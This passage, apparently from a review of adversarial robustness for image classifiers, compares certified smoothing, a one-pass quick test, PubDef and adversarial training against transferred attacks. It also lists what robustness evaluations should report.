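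Zargarbashi and colleagues try to reduce the computation that smoothing needs by using a quick test that takes one pass through the network. They first run the full certificate on a sample of ordinary pictures, then make the quick test strict enough that it rarely accepts pictures the full certificate rejects. A smoothing bound extends this limit on mistaken acceptances to perturbed pictures. The system can rely on the quick test alone or run the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects a picture.

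| Method on ImageNet, L2 radius 0.14 | Passes per picture | Pictures accepted | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 2,000 | 70.06% | For each accepted picture |
| Quick test alone | 51 | 56.11% | On average |
| Quick test, then smoothing | 829 | 72.35% | On average |

All three pass counts include the 50 passes used to choose the label. Under the average guarantee, an attacker can change the label without being rejected on at most 5% of pictures, averaged over possible calibration samples. This assumes that the original pictures come from the same source as the calibration sample, but an attacker who can choose the starting picture, as in many of Gilmer and colleagues' scenarios, could favour pictures that the quick test wrongly accepts. Ordinary smoothing does not have this weakness, because its guarantee applies to each picture.

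### Should defences against transferred attacks come first?

*PubDef* and *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* both argue for prioritizing defense against transferred attacks, because keeping a model secret and limiting queries don't stop an attacker who needs to submit only one image. On this view, model owners should give up clean accuracy only to stop attacks that other security measures can't.

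Whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that it lowers clean accuracy by c points and raises accuracy under attack by g points. If all errors are equally bad, it improves overall accuracy when the share of attacked inputs is greater than

c / (c + g).

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an earlier analysis in which one defence became worthwhile when at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. The table uses the same reasoning for transferred attacks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The undefended network has 96.3% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% under the most damaging attack.

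| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transferred attacks | Worthwhile if attacks exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 0.2% of inputs |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 14% |
| AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% to 53.7% | 44% to 54% |

The comparison is approximate because AD-CERT's accuracy under these attacks is an estimated range and the networks differ in architecture, but the differences in accuracy are very large. PubDef is clearly the better choice for an owner who can keep the weights secret and expects few attacks.

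Certification is more worthwhile if attackers can get the weights, because PubDef relies on keeping them secret, while a certificate still holds when they are known. Gilmer and colleagues quote older advice that secure systems should assume as little as possible about what can stay secret. Certification is therefore most useful for models with public weights and where a single successful attack would do serious harm, provided the certified radius covers the changes attackers are likely to make.

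### What should an evaluation report?

To support a claim about transferred attacks, an evaluation should report:

- The norm and budget of the attack, and the norm and radius of any certificate. If they differ, it should also give the share of altered pictures that fall inside their certified balls.
- The error rate on the same pictures without an attack, and whether abstentions count as errors.
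- Certified accuracy, white-box accuracy and accuracy under transferred attacks, all for the same norm, budget and pictures. These should normally rise in that order. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a model appears more robust to a stronger attacker.
- Results for both ordinary and defended surrogates, preferably including one trained by the target's own method. Ordinary surrogates alone understate the danger to defended models.

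*Defense That Attacks* recommends that anyone evaluating a robust model also test how well adversarial examples computed on it fool other models. This test matters most before the weights are published, because attackers can then use the model as a surrogate to attack other models.
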